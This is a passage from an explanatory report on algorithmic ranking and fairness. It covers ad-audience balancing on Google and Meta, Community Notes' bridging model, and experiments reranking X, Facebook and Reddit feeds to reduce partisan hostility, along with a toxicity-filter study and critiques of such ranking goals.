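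The table gives men's share among users whom Google labelled male or female. The new campaigns ran for six weeks in early 2025.

| Measure | Original campaign | One gender plus unknown users | One gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks campaign: spending | 56.3% | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Clicks campaign: impressions | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Conversions campaign: impressions | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

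Splitting the budget controlled spending well but had less effect on who saw the adverts. In the clicks campaign, the version that included unknown users barely changed men's share of impressions, by an amount well within the margin of error. At the original campaign's scale, that version would have given women about 400 more impressions, compared with over 4,000 under single-gender targeting. In the conversions campaign, where women had a slight lead, single-gender targeting overcorrected in favour of men.

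The likely reason is that women cost more to reach. If a thousand impressions cost $10 for men and $12.50 for women, spending $10 on each group buys 1,000 impressions for men and 800 for women. An advertiser with $20 who wants equal impressions has to spend about $8.89 on men and $11.11 on women, which buys 889 for each. Judging by the clicks campaign's figures for single-gender targeting, women cost roughly 10% more. Corpus and Koenecke therefore advise advertisers to keep adjusting the split as prices change.

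Costs per impression rose as the targeting became narrower. The original campaign cost the least, targeting one gender plus unknown users cost more, and targeting one gender alone cost the most. This is consistent with the earlier result on Meta, where budget splitting was cheaper than VRS, because the comparison here is with a campaign that had no correction. Together the two studies suggest that a platform can even out audiences more cheaply than Meta did, though probably not for free.

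The evidence for the Google method is still limited. The original and split campaigns ran at different times of year, so seasonal changes could explain part of the difference. Some users' gender was also unknown. When the researchers simulated the gender of these users, the new design usually came closer to equality than the original, but the estimated skew towards men grew if most of them were men. The agency also had trouble measuring its adverts, because an outside marketing firm held the data and kept no documentation.

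The agency could choose its own baseline, whereas under VRS, Meta and the Justice Department chose one for every housing advertiser. The people who see the adverts had no say in either case. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off relevance ranking for housing, job and credit adverts.

### After court oversight ended

When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the coverage targets in January 2023, it said that Meta would face court oversight and regular review through June 27, 2026. The court's authority over the case under the settlement ended then, as did the government's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations. The government could now in principle bring a case about more recent conduct, though HUD's retreat from disparate impact makes that less likely.

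Neither Meta nor the department appears to have said publicly whether VRS is still running, or whether Meta still aims for the old targets. The department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from the end of 2024.

Outsiders could investigate without Meta's help, because the paired tests need only an ordinary advertiser's account. Repeating the 18 race tests would cost $720, for 36 adverts at $20 each. If adverts labelled as housing now have the same skewed audiences as unlabelled ones, Meta has probably switched the system off or weakened it.

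## What happened when feeds were ranked for social goals

Meta's system for housing adverts adjusted who saw each advert to meet a target agreed with the government. Researchers have tried something similar with feeds, ranking posts to reduce hostility between political sides. Such a feed pursues the same goal for everyone, unlike one ranked by each user's personal values.

### Turning a goal into a score

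To rank posts for a goal such as "less hostility", a platform needs to score each post on that goal. One way is to measure the attitudes the post expresses. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) turned political scientists' existing survey measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a ranking objective. Software scores each post for those attitudes, and the feed moves high-scoring posts down.

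The other way, called bridging, is to favour posts that people on opposing sides both approve of, whatever the posts express.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-known bridging system is X's Community Notes. It ranks short notes that volunteers write to add context to misleading posts, not the posts themselves. X says it will show a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Twitter launched the system in 2021 as Birdwatch, and YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since started similar programmes.

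An early version of Birdwatch simply required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". Under that rule, a political side that supplied nine-tenths of the raters could get any note it liked displayed. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced it:

predicted rating = general average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general average reflects how often people rate notes as helpful, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The viewpoint match is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term covers whatever approval remains. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) shows that it is roughly the average of the note's ratings after subtracting the other three parts. X displays a note only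 if its note term is high enough.

Like collaborative filtering, the software uses past agreement between raters, in this case to infer who is on the left or the right without anyone labeling them.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes, scoring each 1 for helpful or 0 for unhelpful. The general average is 0.5, all the raters are equally generous, and the two sides' viewpoints are −1 and +1.

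| | Left raters who find it helpful | Right raters who find it helpful | Share of all raters | Viewpoint of note | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 100% | 0% | 80% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Moderately liked note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.2 |

The one-sided note wins a simple vote. But the viewpoint match explains all of its support, since it adds 0.5 to the predicted rating for people on the left and subtracts 0.5 for people on the right. Nothing is left over for the note term. The second note gets 0.2 more than the general average from both sides, and viewpoint can't explain that, so the model credits the note. (The real model also shrinks every term towards zero, and shrinks note terms more than viewpoints, so a note needs broad support to score well.)

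Notes chosen this way had some of the intended effects. Wojcik and colleagues found that people with diverse political views considered the notes helpful, and that people who saw a note on a post were significantly less likely to reshare that post.

But approval from both sides is only a proxy for accuracy. If one side refuses to accept a true correction, the note fails. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of genuinely helpful notes. Agreement also takes time, and notes often appear after a false post has spread. Goyal and colleagues attribute the delay partly to giving every rater equal influence once the model has accounted for viewpoint. On 45 million ratings from the months before the 2024 US election, a version that gave more weight to raters whose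 judgments tracked note quality needed 26–40% fewer ratings to be as accurate. Accuracy here means closeness to the estimate that the model reaches with many more ratings, because there is no independent record of which notes are good.

### Ten days with less hostility on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) more directly tested judging posts by what they express. The researchers recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension reordered each person's feed before it appeared, so they didn't need X's permission.

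A language model checked every political post for eight features that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- wanting to keep socially apart from opponents
- judging facts by which side they help

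A post counted as hostile if it had at least four signs of partisan hostility. A post that only insulted the other party's voters would have one. If it also called them untrustworthy, rejected any compromise and urged readers to drop them as friends, it would have four.

About a third of the political posts that participants saw before the changes began, or roughly one in ten of all posts, met this threshold for hostility, according to a preprint of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

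The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

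The two results support each other, but neither is precise. The true warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts to about three years of change in American attitudes. This helps convey their size, but the study can't show how long they last, because the final survey came a day after the experiment ended. People in the group with fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but not in that final survey. The researchers found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted.

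### Five rankings, three platforms, six months

A much larger experiment tested whether such effects last and whether other ranking rules also work. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of five new rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' usual rankings. A browser extension applied the new rankings to feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025.

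The team chose two of the rankings itself and held a competition for the rest, with academics from related fields as judges.

| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | The research team |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content | The research team |
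| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a well-known conservative supporting a Democrat | Competition judges |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on politics and social issues with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans | Competition judges |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to the person's interests | Competition judges |

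The first two relied on Perspective, a set of classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which also helped to fund those parts of the experiment.

The main measure of affective polarisation combined two gaps between how people saw their own party and the other: how warmly they felt towards each, and how comfortable they were having friends from each. Across all five rankings, this index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth alone, which averaged about 40 degrees, narrowed by 1.5 degrees, equal to about two and a half years of its average rise since the 1980s. This narrowing fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

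The first two columns of figures in the table are in standard deviations, and the others are in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Quality of experience | Time on X | Time on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* | −0.37* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* | −0.46* |
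| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* | +0.06 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 | −0.38* |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* | −0.37* |

Time on Reddit fell by 0.2 minutes a day, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Participants averaged only about three minutes a day on X on their computers, so that was a rise of about a tenth. The researchers don't know why X gained time while Facebook and Reddit lost it. The increase on X is evidence against the common assumption that a platform's own ranking already keeps people on the site for as long as possible.

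The rankings made people's experience slightly worse, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The survey measured this by combining answers about whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly or seen something they considered bad for the world. Add News, which reduced polarisation the most, also worsened people's experience the most. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own account, suggests that news about the other side may just be "kind of a downer", or that the rankings needed more testing with users. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side and support for political violence didn't change.

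Of the five rankings, Diverse Approval is the closest in logic to Community Notes. It had the smallest effect on polarisation, but the experiment was too small to show that any one ranking worked better than another. It is also a poor test of bridging because no Democrats or Republicans rated the posts. Instead, a language model estimated how valuable an average member of each party would find a post, from 1 to 5, and the post qualified if both estimates were at least 3. The team didn't systematically check these estimates against real people's opinions.

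### How much a small effect is worth

The effect on polarisation is slightly smaller than the margin of error in Meta's 2020 experiments, so they could easily have missed it, and the new results may not contradict the old ones. The results could also differ because Meta's experiments changed the order or sources of posts and didn't select for bridging content, which is the explanation the Challenge's team favours.

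Stray and colleagues give several reasons why a platform that adopted these rankings might see a larger effect. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Like Meta's experiments, this one couldn't measure effects on participants' friends or on what people write. The researchers expect those effects to reduce hostility further, but users might instead learn to express contempt in words that a classifier rates as reasonable.

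A better argument for changing the ranking is durability. In earlier studies, single interventions such as a conversation or a quiz reduced polarisation by an average of 5.4 degrees, but it is seriously doubted how long such gains last. A ranking keeps working for as long as the platform uses it, and six months is probably long enough for the novelty to wear off.

Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though dropping out was equally common in the treated and control groups. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X in the weeks before the changes, the estimated effect on polarisation fell to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The rankings may work mostly on X, or the remaining sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

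Some members of the team are now building open-source software that would let Bluesky users subscribe to feeds of this kind.

### Hiding toxic posts made people more anxious

Three of the same researchers also worked on *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a University of Warwick working paper with a less welcome result. The experiment followed 664 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. For some participants, a browser extension hid every post and comment with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.33, meaning that at least about a third of human reviewers would be expected to call it toxic. Some people in the control group saw everything, while others had a similar number of posts hidden at random.

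The filter cut toxic content from about 8% of what people saw to almost nothing, but their symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group. The share with at least moderate symptoms on either of two standard questionnaires rose by 12 percentage points, from a starting level of 31%. Hiding posts at random had no such effect, so gaps in the feed were probably not the cause. The results were similar during the 2024 election campaign and in a second round in 2025, and symptoms were still higher twelve weeks after the start.

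The researchers think the filter cut people off from one another. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The increase was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear leaning came from the user's own side. If the filter hides a friend's angry post about a new law, the user avoids some unpleasantness but also doesn't find out what the friend cares about.

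This explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't test it separately. The team also asked fewer people about loneliness, because it added those questions after the first round's main follow-up survey. The main results include fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropping out was unrelated to which group they were in.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the Challenge, where the ranking that moved toxic posts down left well-being almost unchanged. That experiment was precise enough to rule out a fall in well-being of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. The results may differ because people in the Challenge could still reach the toxic posts by scrolling, and the ranking also moved constructive posts up. Another possible reason is that the Challenge measured how cheerful and rested people felt, not clinical symptoms. An experiment that randomly assigned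 people to hiding or downranking and gave everyone the same questionnaires could show which explanation is right.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues see reason for platforms to act on toxic posts. They cite evidence that online hate speech leads to violence against minorities, a harm that a survey of the people reading the feed wouldn't measure. They suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or filtering friends' posts more lightly than those of influencers and institutions.

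### Is less hostility the right goal?

All these experiments measure success against a goal that researchers chose and participants didn't know. Who may legitimately choose such a goal is a question about public authority, but people can also disagree about the goal itself.

Critics can point out that hostility is sometimes deserved. If one party tried to overturn an election, a voter could sensibly feel colder towards it, but a feeling thermometer would record only more polarisation. The gap between a person's ratings of the two parties is an even stranger target. If someone rates their own party at 80 and the other at 40, the gap shrinks from 40 to 38.5 whether they warm to the other party by 1.5 degrees or cool towards their own by 1.5 degrees. In the Challenge, about half of the estimated improvement came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, though neither the cooling nor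 the warming was statistically significant by itself.

Stray and colleagues reply that they want to shift conflict from destructive to constructive forms, not eliminate it or enforce consensus. They draw on theories that treat open conflict as a healthy part of democracy. They consider affective polarisation harmful because it reduces trust, makes governing harder and can lead to political violence.

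That defence depends partly on disputed facts. The researchers acknowledge that other scholars have found little evidence that affective polarisation increases support for undemocratic behaviour or violence. Their own rankings reduced polarisation without reducing support for violence. This is what one would expect if the link were weak, but the fall in polarisation may have been too small to produce a measurable change anyway. The case for the goal is stronger if friendlier relations between opponents are worth having for their own sake, but that is a value judgment the experiments can't settle.

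### Whose idea of toxicity?

Perspective counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A classifier trained on this definition tends to reflect the larger group's interpretation, as do the models that rate posts for personal values.

Averaging reviewers' opinions can fail a small group in two ways. Suppose a tenth of reviewers belong to a minority, and all of them, but no other reviewers, recognise a post as a coded insult. The post scores 0.10, and the Warwick filter leaves it up. Now suppose 40% of reviewers dislike a blunt way of joking that the minority use among themselves. Those jokes score 0.40, and the filter removes them. The classifier would be accurate in both cases, because it correctly predicted the reviewers' average opinion.

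Classifiers can also measure something other than what they are named for. The Challenge's team dropped a "nuance" classifier because it mostly detected long comments, and a profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive posts.

Piccardi and colleagues used a published list of threats to democracy and a language model whose scores closely matched human judgments, which makes their rule easier to inspect than a general toxicity score. But the list is not neutral, since a voter who thinks the other party is dangerous may see it as a duty to oppose cooperating with that party.

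### Anger and justified protest

People who protest against an injustice are often angry, and some of these rankings penalize anger. The "moral outrage" classifier detects anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards, and much of what any protest movement writes would fit that description.

The Challenge published its weights, so the effect can be calculated. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic gives each of six good qualities a weight of 1/6, and moral outrage a weight of −1/18. Suppose a hypothetical post about a factory owner who locked the fire exits before a fatal blaze scores 0.6 for reasoning, 0.6 for compassion, 0.9 for moral outrage and zero for everything else. A second post, politely thanking a local sports club, scores 0.5 for respect and 0.5 for affinity.

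| | Score for good qualities | Penalty for outrage | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory post | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Sports club post | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

Without the penalty, the factory post ranks first, as it would under plain Uprank Bridging. With the penalty, it drops below the thank-you note. The weight on outrage is small, so an angry post with enough good qualities can still rank high. But between similar posts, the calmer one ranks higher even if the anger is justified.

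Bridging can disadvantage protest even when it doesn't penalise anger. In a segregated town, a calm request for equal seats on the buses would have pleased one side and annoyed the other, so it would have had a low note term. This problem is less serious for Community Notes, where a failed note leaves the original post in place, than for a feed that used the same formula to decide which posts people see.

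The researchers have partial answers. Both Piccardi's experiment and the Challenge's toxicity ranking moved posts down without deleting them. Piccardi's rule ignores anger itself, so an attack on a factory owner would not be moved down unless it had four of the eight features. Stray and colleagues note that Add News reduced polarisation without pushing any particular kind of post down, so penalties aren't strictly necessary. But Add News also made people's experience worse, and of the rankings the team chose itself, only the one with penalties significantly reduced polarisation.

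Nobody has yet measured how much protest these rankings hid. The Challenge's team recorded 196 million posts and comments that participants saw, but it hadn't analysed the text when it announced its results. Researchers could use those records to check whether posts about subjects such as police violence or abortion fell further down the feed than equally popular posts on other subjects, and who wrote the ones that did.
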